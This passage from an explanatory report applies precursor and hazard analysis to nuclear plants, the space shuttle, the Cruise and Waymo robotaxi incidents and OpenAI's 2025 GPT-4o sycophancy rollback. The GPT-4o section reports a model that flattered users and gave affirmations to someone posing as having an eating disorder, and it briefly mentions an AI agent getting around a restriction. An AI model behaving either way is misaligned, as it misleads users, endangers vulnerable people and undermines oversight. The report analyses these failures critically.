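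An event generally counts as a precursor if either figure is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if either is at least 1 in 1,000. The precursor threshold can be higher for disruptions. An event must then score at least as high as a permanent loss of the plant's normal means of removing heat, which excludes routine shutdowns.

An event's outcome is a poor guide to its score. In December 1977, less than three months after the valve stuck at Davis-Besse, a test showed that neither of the plant's two emergency feedwater pumps worked properly. Nothing else happened, yet the NRC scored this event at 3 in 100, thirty times the stuck valve's score. The highest score on the NRC's list, 4 in 10, went to a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama, which an engineer started while using a candle to look for air leaks. Three Mile Island is not on the list because its core was damaged.

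### The 2002 corrosion and recent results

In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole in the reactor vessel's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the water. The NRC put the risk of core damage from the plant's condition at 6 in 1,000. That figure also accounts for a drain that debris might have clogged and injection pumps that might have failed. The plant would have needed both if the lining had burst. The NRC's inspection programme normally assesses each failing by itself, while the ASP programme combines all the faults present at once. This matters because two modest faults can be dangerous together.

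The list contains no significant precursor after 2002. The NRC must report such events to Congress as abnormal occurrences, and the Federal Register (2026) records none at commercial reactors in fiscal year 2025.

*Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) shows that few events reach the precursor threshold. Plants filed 165 event reports in 2024. Initial screening removed 141, and nine of the remaining 24 proved to be precursors. A tenth precursor came from an inspection finding. The 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 were the fewest in any ten-year period of the programme. Two of them, both losses of outside power, made up about 65% of the total risk, so a plant manager who watched only the count could miss most of the risk.

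The threshold also affects the count. In March 2024, a transformer fire shut down the Waterford plant in Louisiana. The event scored 6 in a million but did not count as a precursor because the plant's threshold was 18 in a million. A power loss at South Texas in July counted, although it scored only 4 in a million. Hunter takes the lack of any rising trend as evidence that oversight remains effective, but with about seven precursors a year, only a fairly large change would be noticeable. He also notes 16 precursors involving emergency diesel generators in three years, which equals the record.

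### From precursors to an accident rate

Serious accidents are so rare that counting them gives a very rough estimate of their rate. Lewis (1984) proposed splitting the estimate in two:

accident rate = precursor rate × probability that a precursor becomes an accident

Precursors are common enough for analysts to update the first factor from experience. They assume that the number of events follows a Poisson distribution, as with the allergy device's omissions. They describe their initial belief about the rate with a gamma distribution with parameters *a* and *b*. Its mean is *a*/*b*, and it works as though they had already seen *a* events in *b* years. After *n* more events in *t* years, the new mean is (*a* + *n*) / (*b* + *t*).

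A training example from the NRC concerns losses of outside power. Industry experience gives *a* = 1.58 and *b* = 43.96 years, or 0.036 losses a year. The plant in question then has one loss in 9.2 years:

(1.58 + 1) / (43.96 + 9.2) = 2.58 / 53.16 ≈ 0.049 a year

If 1 loss in 10,000 leads to core damage, the estimated accident rate rises from 3.6 to 4.9 in a million per year, an increase of 35%. Learning only that the plant had gone nine years without an accident would have barely changed the estimate.

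The new rate has a 90% chance of lying between about 0.01 and 0.11 a year. The second factor is usually a bigger concern. If its true value is 1 in 1,000, the accident estimate is ten times too low, and counting more power losses will never reveal the error.

Early ASP studies used precursors to estimate the risk from the whole American nuclear industry. Sattison reports a severe core damage rate of about 1 in 435 reactor-years for 1969 to 1979, and about 1 in 6,250 for 1980 and 1981. He attributes the drop to better equipment and extra protection after Three Mile Island, but warns against inferring long-term trends from ASP reports, because the selection rules and the models kept changing.

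### O-rings and foam

NASA had plenty of precursors for both of its space shuttle disasters. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and hot gas was not supposed to reach them. On several flights it did, and partly burned them. In one case the gas eroded a ring by a third of its radius, and NASA described the remaining two-thirds as a safety factor of three. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Feynman objected that a ring not designed to erode has no safety factor once it does. He also found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, or about 1 in 68.

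Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986 with seven people on board, after its O-rings failed in cold weather. *Understanding Accident Precursors* counts every earlier launch on which gas got past an O-ring as a precursor, because the rings would have failed on those launches too if the weather had been cold enough.

The data could have shown this beforehand. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* plots the damaged flights by temperature, which shows no clear pattern, and then adds the undamaged flights in a second plot. In the second plot, all four flights at 63°F (17°C) or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones with a probability of about 1 in 300. As with the long records in the allergy example,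 the pattern appears only when analysts include the exposure, which here means all the flights, damaged or not.

NASA's designers had also required that the shuttle's external fuel tank shed no debris, but Columbia needed more than 300 new heat-shield tiles after its first flight in 1981, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. The Board's *History As Cause* (2003) says that foam may have come off the tank on every mission, and that one particular piece came off on about 10% of the flights with usable evidence. Each safe landing made the foam loss seem more acceptable, the Board wrote in a passage quoted in Human Factors 101's *Space Shuttle Columbia*. In January 2003 the same piece hit Columbia's wing, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven crew members. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* explains how the sociologist Diane Vaughan's phrase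 "normalization of deviance", which Haddon-Cave later applied to the Nimrod, fits both disasters.

Before 2003, the same piece of foam was known to have come off on six flights, all of which landed safely. If each of those flights had carried a 39% chance of disaster, there would have been a 5% chance that all six would land safely. These landings were therefore very weak evidence that the foam was harmless.

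### Did the barriers hold, or did one fail?

People can read a near miss as proof that the barriers held or as the loss of a barrier. Both readings are partly true, and Lewis's formula accounts for both. A near miss raises the first factor because it is another precursor, and lowers the second because it did not become an accident.

Suppose engineers expect foam to hit a shuttle once in 1,000 flights and expect 1 hit in 100 to be fatal, a risk of 1 in 100,000 per flight. They then find that foam hits 1 flight in 10, and six hits in a row do no serious harm. If their original estimate of fatal hits carried about as much weight as seeing 100 hits with one fatal, the six new hits lower it to 1 in 106. The risk per flight still rises to 1 in 1,060, because hits are 100 times as frequent as expected and the estimated chance that a hit is fatal has fallen by only 6%.

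Near misses are more reassuring when they occur about as often as the analysis predicted and a barrier stopped them as designed. It also helps if tests show a margin under the worst conditions of use. The O-rings met none of these conditions. At Davis-Besse the operators did close the block valve, which was a real barrier, but the low power gave them extra time that operators at full power could not count on.

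### Objections

Analysts can score an event only if they know an accident it could lead to, which was a serious limitation even for nuclear power. In 1990 the programme identified 28 precursors and another 53 events that looked potentially significant but that analysts could not practically score, often for lack of information. By 1997, after years of work on the models, there were no such unscored events. Sattison argues that a noteworthy event with no place in the model may mean that the model is inadequate. NASA later built a method around this idea. *An Accident Precursor Analysis Process Tailored for NASA Space Systems* treats differences between anomalies and risk models as the leading sign of an underappreciated risk, and *Development of NASA's Accident Precursor Analysis Process* describes how Maggio, Groen and colleagues developed the method by applying it to the shuttle orbiter.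 An event that nobody can score may therefore deserve more attention than one with a low score, although this approach works only for events that somebody notices and reports.

Many calculations also assume that barriers fail independently. The event tree above assumes that operators who miss the open valve still keep the injection running 99 times in 100. At Three Mile Island, both barriers failed because operators mistakenly believed the valve was shut. If operators who miss the valve cut back injection nine times in ten, the CCDP rises from 0.0012 to 0.09, about 75 times higher. The O-rings had a similar weakness, since cold stiffened the backup ring as well as the first.

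*A Bayesian method for analyzing dependencies in precursor data* (1995) criticises earlier methods for assuming that failures are independent, and argues that learning how one failure affects another is among the greatest benefits of studying precursors. The remedy is to estimate each barrier's chance of failing given what has already failed. A risk table that the National Academies published after the Challenger accident has a column for this probability. To estimate a second barrier's chance of failing after the first, analysts need enough cases in which the first failed, and these are hard to find.

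The most disputed objection is that minor events may have different causes from major ones. Preventing sprained ankles at a reactor site does not prevent core damage. *A Bayesian Escalation Model to Predict Nuclear Accidents and Risk* instead treats severe accidents as a subset of minor incidents that escalated. This is reasonable where the minor event is an actual step towards the major one, as a stuck relief valve is, but it is a bad assumption for incidents in general. Even totals of genuine precursors can mislead, since two power losses accounted for most of a decade's risk. The ASP programme largely avoids the problem of differing causes by requiring a path from each event to core damage. Analysts elsewhere should do the same before using a falling number of small incidents as evidence of safety.

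### Scoring precursors in an AI system

The same method can work for an AI product with a well-defined harm. In the log for the allergy device, 1 omission in 50 is assumed to lead to a reaction. An invented tree could split that rate into three steps: the doctor relies on the summary half the time, the pharmacy misses the problem 1 time in 5, and the patient reacts 1 time in 5, which gives 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02.

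Suppose the pharmacy's automatic allergy checker stops working for a week, and staff without it miss four problems in five. The chance that an omission causes a reaction rises by 0.06 to 0.08. The device writes about 15,400 summaries a week, with about 0.46 omissions at the observed rate, so the fault adds 0.46 × 0.06, or roughly a 1 in 36 chance of a reaction. That would justify an urgent repair even though no patient came to harm. The tree also shows that if the pharmacy relies on the same summary as the doctor, it will miss every omission, and the chance that an omission causes a reaction is 1 in 10.

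Incidents involving general-purpose AI are much harder to score. Core damage is a single, clearly defined outcome, and American nuclear plants must by law report failures of their safety functions, with NRC inspectors permanently on site to catch unreported ones. Sattison also considers mature risk models a condition for a good precursor programme. A developer whose AI agent gets around a restriction has no comparable model of what could follow, so the probabilities in its event tree would be little better than guesses. The developer could still draw the tree, use wide probability ranges and see which barriers the outcome depends on. It would also need someone with the authority to act on the result, since people can fail to act even on clear signals, as happened at OpenAI in 2026.

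## Robotaxi recalls at Cruise and Waymo

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Two years later, driverless cars operated by Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, kept passing school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Nobody has reported an injury to a child from these passes, so they resemble the precursors that the NRC scores at nuclear plants. In both cases, a feature meant to keep the car out of other people's way made it move when it should have stayed still. Both companies changed their software and filed recalls. A year after Waymo's change, federal investigators are still investigating whether it worked.

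### Measurements that can prove a claim false

Under UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, companies write a safety case and keep testing it after launch with safety performance indicators (SPIs). An SPI ties a measurement to a claim in the safety case and sets a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false, and the company has to change the system or the argument. Ordinary performance metrics, such as a fleet's weekly mileage or average pick-up time, aren't tied to such claims, so they can rise or fall without contradicting the safety case.

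The thresholds in these three examples are invented.

| Claim in the safety case | Measurement | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cars stay stopped for a school bus with its signals on | Illegal passes per 10,000 encounters with stopped buses | More than 1 |
| Remote staff give cars correct answers about school buses | Wrong answers in a weekly sample of 1,000, checked against video | More than 1 |
| After hitting a person, a car stays still until a human has checked underneath it | Movements without that check | Any |

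Each indicator can cross its threshold before anyone gets hurt. The second measures people, because the safety case relies on them as well as on the software. Lee and colleagues propose a similar approach for AI systems in general, linking safety claims to live metrics so that monitoring results update the safety case.

### Duties after launch

The standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise in road vehicles when nothing has broken, because the design falls short or people misuse the vehicle in foreseeable ways. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) explains how companies judge the remaining risk. One criterion is that the automated function should be no riskier than a competent human driver. Companies then turn this criterion into measurable targets for particular kinds of situations.

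Abbaspour and colleagues also show how a fault analysis can miss such hazards. They assessed a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. In the fault analysis, it received the lowest rating, which calls for no special safety measures, because the driver remained responsible for the car. An ISO 21448 analysis found that the software could misjudge the road and switch the feature on where it was unsafe, possibly causing severe injuries. A feature that makes way for buses could look just as harmless in a fault analysis.

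ISO 21448 also requires manufacturers to plan field monitoring before launch, assess the risk of any problems found, and act if that risk is unreasonable. The standard is voluntary in the United States. In the EU, Regulation 2022/1426 legally requires in-service monitoring and reporting for fully automated vehicles.

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles under its Standing General Order. A 2025 amendment gives them five days to report the most serious ones. The order is the main federal reporting duty in the United States, but it does not apply when a car passes a school bus without touching anything. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) shows that the investigation file listed no reports from the manufacturer and one from the media when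 the agency opened its investigation of Waymo in October 2025.

### A person under the car

In the Cruise collision, a human driver hit the pedestrian first and threw her into the path of the driverless car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then classified the collision as a side impact, although the car had run her over. The car was programmed to pull out of traffic after a side impact. The engineering firm Exponent, which analysed the crash for Cruise, found that a side camera had her legs in view throughout, but the software did not keep track of her.

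Pulling over was a control for a real hazard, since a car stopped in the road can cause a second crash or block an ambulance. San Francisco's fire department had complained about driverless cars in its way. Whatever Cruise's hazard log contained, this control did not account for a person trapped under the car, and in that situation the manoeuvre meant to make the car safe caused the harm.

Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, who led the drafting of UL 4600, examines the crash in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). He faults the software for misjudging the scene after the car's own collision and for moving too readily. He also thinks the car should have responded better to the danger in the next lane before that collision. This problem would need a separate log entry, because keeping the car still afterwards would not prevent the collision.

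Cruise's recall in November 2023 updated the software in 950 vehicles to keep them stationary after more kinds of collision. The change was sensible, but it still relied on the car to identify the kind of collision correctly. A stronger requirement would keep the car still after any contact that might involve a person until a human has confirmed that nobody is underneath. This would block lanes more often, but a company could limit the disruption by answering requests for confirmation quickly.

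Cruise estimated in its recall filing that, without the fix, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a driver. At that rate, Cruise could have expected between 0.05 and 0.5 such collisions over that distance, so a clean record before October 2023 would have been poor evidence that the design was safe.

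### What Cruise left out

Cruise staff met state and federal regulators the day after the crash. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that Cruise hired to investigate its response, found that the staff already knew about the dragging but did not mention it. They meant to let a video show it, but poor internet connections interfered with the playback. Cruise's early written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. The law firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, among other things, but found that the staff had not intended to mislead regulators at the meetings.

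The omitted dragging was the part of the event that mattered most for a hazard analysis. Without it, the crash looked as if a human driver had started it and the robotaxi could not have avoided it, which suggests a review outcome of "no change". Cruise's engineers had the full data, but regulators could not question the pull-over rule, and nothing prompted other operators to check theirs. Cruise kept its driverless cars on the road for more than three weeks after the crash. California suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, and two days later the company stopped driverless operations nationwide.

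In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and a separate $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December. Koopman points out that the outside investigators had no mandate to make safety recommendations, so their reports detail who told whom what but leave readers to work out the engineering lessons.

### How Waymo's cars came to pass school buses

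Waymo explained the cause of its recall more clearly. According to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a long-standing feature kept its cars from impeding priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then stopped for a school bus, calculated that they were in its way, and drove on while its red lights were still flashing.

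The hazard came from the combination of the feature and better prediction. The feature had caused no known trouble of this kind before, and better prediction sounds like an improvement. A review of only the changes in the August release could easily have missed the hazard, because the rules for buses and priority vehicles had not changed.

On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring recorded a car slowing to 5 mph for a school bus and then passing the bus's extended stop arm. The company later identified this as the first known event, though it led to no citation. On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car drove around the front of a school bus and down its other side while students were getting off. Media coverage of the Atlanta incident prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October. The agency reasoned that there had probably been other such incidents, because Waymo's cars were driving about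 two million miles a week.

The Atlanta case prompted the Austin school district to check its bus camera footage, which showed Waymo vehicles illegally passing its school buses, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The district's bus drivers had reported nothing. The cameras send suspected violations to a contractor, whose staff filter them before the district's police decide whether to issue a citation, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. The violations were on video for weeks before anyone looked for a pattern.

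Waymo first said that the bus in the Atlanta case was blocking a driveway its car was leaving, and that the car could not see the lights or the stop sign, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. This may well be true, but an explanation based on the circumstances of one incident gives no reason to look for others. Waymo's engineers found the software cause in October, when they analysed a rise in the rate of such events.

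### Violations after the fix

On 30 October Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided not to wait for the next regular software release. The company validated a fix and installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. It decided on a recall on 2 December. Eight days earlier, an NHTSA official had asked whether it planned to file one, in an email released as Topka (2025), *School Bus Follow Up Austin*. Waymo owned all 3,067 recalled vehicles and knew which software each one had, so it was able to finish the repair before it filed the paperwork.

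Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter from the district's lawyers dated 20 November, reports 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Five came after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo had assured the district that updates were in place. One of those five occurred while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district was unconvinced by Waymo's response and told the company to stop driving during the hours when children travel to and from school.

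Those five violations are weak evidence of whether the fix worked. The latest was on 14 November and the rollout ended on 17 November, so some or all of the cars may still have had the old software. The assurance was premature, since Waymo sent it on the day the rollout began. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo which software version each car had at the time of each incident.

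FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* describes a violation on 1 December, which is much better evidence because every affected car had the update by then. The violation shows that the hazard remained, but not whether the same fault was responsible.

The cause of a violation on 12 January 2026 is clearer. According to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus and sent a remote assistant a prompt asking whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This happened at 7:55 a.m., during hours the district had asked Waymo to avoid. Forty days earlier, NHTSA had asked Waymo about the role of remote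 assistance around school buses.

On the facts so far, the November software fix may have worked as designed on 12 January, since the car did not itself determine that it was in the way. But the car's visible behaviour and the risk to the children were the same as in September. An incident can therefore be consistent with a successful fix for one cause and still show that the hazard is not under control.

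The company's wording of the hazard therefore affects which incidents a log entry covers. Waymo's recall describes cars that stop or begin to stop for a bus and then proceed too early. NHTSA's information request covers any pass while a bus is preparing to load, loading, finishing, or showing its stop arm. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault in its recall, while Austin alone had counted 19 violations by 20 November. Waymo's count therefore missed at least seven, either because they had other causes or because nobody had sent Waymo a citation. A log entry called "car passes a stopped school bus" would include every violation and list the prediction fault and the remote assistant's error as two causes. An entry for the prediction fault alone could be closed in November 2025 while the hazard remained, much as the RAF replaced a duct on its Nimrods without removing the fire hazard.

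### The comparison with human drivers

Waymo told Axios that it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers at handling school buses (*Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). That would meet one of the criteria that companies use under ISO 21448. Human drivers set a low standard, since five other vehicles also passed the bus in the January incident.

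The Austin figures do not show whether Waymo's cars illegally pass stopped school buses more often than other vehicles do. The district now records a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. Over a 36-week school year, that is about 194 a week, of which Waymo's 1.5 would be roughly 1 in 130. Waymo's cars did better than average only if they made up more than 1 in 130 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. NHTSA asked how often each car had encountered a stopped bus, but the answer is not public.

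Texas law makes no exception for cars that break it less often than people do, so Waymo would still fall short of the legal requirement even if its cars compared favourably with human drivers. Waymo's errors are also easier to correct than human ones, because one update reaches every car. It is reasonable to expect a company with that advantage to use it to do better than the average human driver.

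### How things stand

NHTSA closed its original investigation on 6 November 2026 and opened a recall query to examine whether the fix was adequate and why incidents continued. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles, about three-quarters of the vehicles Waymo owns. The agency said that most of the incidents it had identified came after the rollout ended, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), but the total is confidential. The query could lead NHTSA to demand a further recall, but Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) stresses that it is not a finding that the fix failed.

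Waymo replied that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. The two statements are compatible.

By itself, "most incidents came after the fix" is weak evidence of failure. The period after the fix was much longer. If incidents continued throughout, the rate could have fallen by half and most would still have come afterwards. But suppose they really did stop in March. Going by a typical school calendar, there were about 13 weeks of school before the rollout ended and about 15 between then and the end of March. For most incidents to fall in those 15 weeks, the weekly rate can have dropped by only a little over a tenth. The likeliest reading is that the November fix achieved little by itself and that something Waymo did later worked. (A larger fleet, or more school districts checking their footage, would make the fix look worse than it was.)

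Austin's count fits this reading. It rose from 19 on 20 November to 24 by mid-January, an increase of five in about five weeks of school. The old rate would have produced about 7.5 in that time, but five or fewer would still occur by chance 24% of the time, so the drop in the rate is too small to count as evidence of improvement.

If Waymo's statement is right, the absence of citations since March is stronger evidence. At one a week, Austin alone should have produced about 20 citations in the roughly 20 school weeks from April to early November. Chance cannot plausibly explain why there were none, but a change in detection could. A citation requires a bus with a working camera, a contractor who forwards the clip and a police officer who agrees there was a violation, and Waymo's first known event did not produce one. Waymo could strengthen its case by publishing how many passes its own monitoring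 has found since March, and out of how many encounters.

The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of the Austin incidents. NHTSA is separately investigating a collision in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January, causing minor injuries. That collision did not involve passing a school bus, so it belongs under a different hazard.

### The rule of three

If a fleet drives n miles without a certain kind of event, the rate of such events is below about 3/n per mile with 95% confidence, provided that the rate is constant, the events are independent and nobody missed any. This is because, at a true rate of p per mile, the chance of n miles without an event is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. The same rule gives the 300,000 clean summaries that the allergy device's manufacturer needed.

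Applying the rule to fatal crashes requires hundreds of millions of miles of driving, because American drivers have only about one fatal crash per 100 million miles. Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025. If a fleet drove that far without a fatal crash, the result would show only that its rate was below three per 100 million miles, three times the human rate. Showing that the fleet was no worse than human drivers would take 300 million miles without a fatal crash, or almost three years at two million miles a week. A single fatal crash in that time, whoever caused it, would raise the requirement to about 474 million miles.

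School-bus encounters provide an answer much sooner. Waymo says it has thousands of them every week (Education Week, 2026). If the figure is 3,000, Austin's 1.5 violations a week put the rate before the fix at 1 in 2,000 encounters or higher, since other cities had violations too. To rule out a rate of 1 in 2,000, Waymo would need 6,000 encounters without a violation, which would take two weeks of school. The violation on 1 December, exactly two weeks after the rollout ended, showed that the fix had not eliminated violations.

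Counting injured children would have been unacceptable, and it would not have shown whether a fix worked. If 1 illegal pass in 1,000 injured a child, then 1.5 passes a week would lead to an injury about once in 18 school years. Even a fix that did nothing would show no injuries for most of that time. Safety cases for rare harms therefore need leading indicators, which track precursors instead of the harm itself.

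As with the Nimrod's fuel leaks, though, the number of violations can fall while the danger stays the same. Passing a school bus at 5 mph beside an empty pavement and passing one while a student is still in the road each count as one violation. A company should therefore also count passes made while a child is outside the bus, and set a much lower threshold for them.

### Miles driven before an update

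A car's earlier record may not apply after a software update, just as the allergy device's may not apply after its model was retrained. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles before the August release changed how they predicted other road users' behaviour.

Restarting the mileage count after every release would be the most cautious policy, but no release would ever accumulate enough miles. The affected software was current for 11 weeks, from 20 August to 5 November. Even if the whole fleet had used it throughout, the cars would have driven only about 22 million miles, less than a tenth of the mileage needed to support a claim about fatal crashes.

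Suppose a fleet has driven 100 million miles on old software versions and 10 million on the new one, with no serious crashes on either. Engineers can give the old miles partial weight, as long as they show how much the result depends on the weight they choose.

| Weight given to old miles | Effective miles | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 110 million | 1 in 37 million |
| Half | 60 million | 1 in 20 million |
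| None | 10 million | 1 in 3.3 million |

The choice of weight changes the bound by a factor of 11. No formula can supply the weight, because it depends on what the update could affect. If a release changes only the in-car display, the earlier miles probably still count as evidence. A release that changes how the car predicts other vehicles' behaviour casts doubt on every claim that relies on those predictions, including some about features the release didn't modify. The mileage count for those claims should restart, and the company needs other evidence while the new miles accumulate.

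Recorded encounters are the best candidate. A company with thousands of them each week can run them through a new version in simulation before release and check whether the simulated car stays put. The set should permanently include every violation, along with cases where the car behaved well, so that an improvement elsewhere cannot undo the fix unnoticed. Replay would not catch the cause of the 12 January case, because a person gave the wrong answer. To cover that cause, Waymo would also have to show old clips to its remote assistants and count how often they answer wrongly.

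## GPT-4o and the recognition of sycophancy as a hazard

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. The fault was hard to see because the users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, but took until October to add tests for two related dangers, emotional reliance on the chatbot and bad responses to people with signs of psychosis or mania.

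### What changed in training

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains such updates. Developers first train the model to imitate ideal answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include accuracy, safety, and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape how the model behaves.

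The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company described no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so it is uncertain how much the ratings signal contributed.

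Users' immediate ratings may be misleading, however. Someone who asks about a poor business plan may rate an enthusiastic answer highly, then lose money on the plan a year later. In its first post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time.

### The release decision

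OpenAI checked the update in four ways before releasing it.

| Check | Result | Why it did not stop the update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests of coding, maths, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good | None measured sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Did not block the release | They dealt mostly with malicious users |
| Expert testers | Some felt the model was "slightly off" | Nobody named sycophancy as the problem |
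| A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new version | Users seemed to like it | People often like agreement |

OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and researchers were studying emotional reliance. The company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. But nobody had turned any of this into a release test, so OpenAI had a requirement that it did not verify. Similarly, the hazard log for the Nimrod had an entry for fire that nobody had properly assessed.

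OpenAI trusted the positive test results over the testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call". The A/B test deserved less weight because it was not independent of the training. OpenAI had rewarded the model for answers that users liked and then checked whether users liked its answers, so a larger test would have made the result more precise but still misleading.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report that one user, who pretended to have an eating disorder, asked ChatGPT for affirmations about hunger and received them. By Sunday, OpenAI's staff could see a problem with the model's behavior. They changed the system prompt that night to reduce the effect. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty layer was easy to find because the fault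 had arrived with a new version of the model. OpenAI could also act quickly because it still had an earlier version to go back to, as Airbus did with the A320.

The company then announced changes to its release process:

- Problems with behaviour, including hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, can block a launch. Testers' judgement can be enough evidence, even if the A/B test looks good.
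- Release tests will include sycophancy.
- Some updates will go first to volunteers.
- Hands-on testing will count for more in the final decision.
- Staff will improve the offline and A/B tests, and test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec.
- OpenAI will announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI's most important change was to let its tests of hallucination and deception block a launch, where before it had used them mainly to track progress. But the company set no thresholds, so much depends on who judges the testers' unease and whether that person also has a launch date to meet.

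### Emotional reliance, psychosis and mania

OpenAI also admitted that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. A correct 2024 analysis of ChatGPT's hazards could have become wrong by 2025 even if the model had stayed the same, because people were using it differently.

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its systems had sometimes failed to behave as intended in sensitive situations, and said it was strengthening safeguards for long conversations. In September, it said it was starting to send some conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). On 3 October, it updated ChatGPT's default model.

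OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, estimated how common the dangerous conversations were. Staff wrote detailed guides to each type of conversation, asked outside experts to review the definitions, and looked for matching cases in real traffic. The categories overlap, and the numbers of people below are probably low because they are based on the 500 million weekly users that OpenAI reported in April.

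| Possible signs of | Weekly users | People | Messages | Automated test score, August to October | Undesired responses in clinicians' ratings, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 350,000 | 0.01% | 27% to 92% | 39% fewer |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 750,000 | 0.05% | 77% to 91% | 52% fewer |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 750,000 | 0.03% | 50% to 97% | 42% fewer |

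OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such estimates a lot. Suppose 700 people in a million show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of everyone else. It would flag 630 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly, so the raw count would be more than twice the true number. OpenAI did not publish its own detector's error rates.

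More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped with the work, for instance by writing ideal answers or rating the model's answers. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed over 1,800 responses and agreed with one another 71–77% of the time, about as often as two raters would if each independently reached the right verdict 85% of the time. Either the ratings contain a fair amount of error or the right response is often unclear.

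Three measures of improvement on psychosis and mania differ widely. Failures on the automated test fell by about 90%, OpenAI's estimate of failures in real traffic fell by 65%, and the clinicians found 39% fewer undesired responses. The clinicians' figure is the lowest even though their baseline was GPT-4o, which OpenAI considered worse in mental health emergencies than the August model used as the baseline for the other two. A likely reason for the gap is that OpenAI used the same guides to train and grade the model. The clinicians may also have seen harder cases, but their figure deserves the most trust because it depends least on OpenAI's definitions.

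The tests for emotional reliance and mental health did not exist when OpenAI released the August model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports the results of running them on that model later. The model passed 27% of the mental-health cases, compared with 87% on an existing test about self-harm intent. OpenAI built these tests from cases that its models handled badly, so neither score represents typical use, but the gap suggests that the company had improved what it already measured. When OpenAI repeated its older tests on the October model, most scores improved, but the hallucination rate on a set of factual questions rose from 49% to 52%.

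OpenAI included both new tests in its safety review of GPT-5.1 before releasing the model in November. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) complained of "vanishingly little detail" about what these tests contain. Outsiders can see that a score has improved, but without that detail they can't judge whether it is good enough.

### Lawsuits and the question of cause

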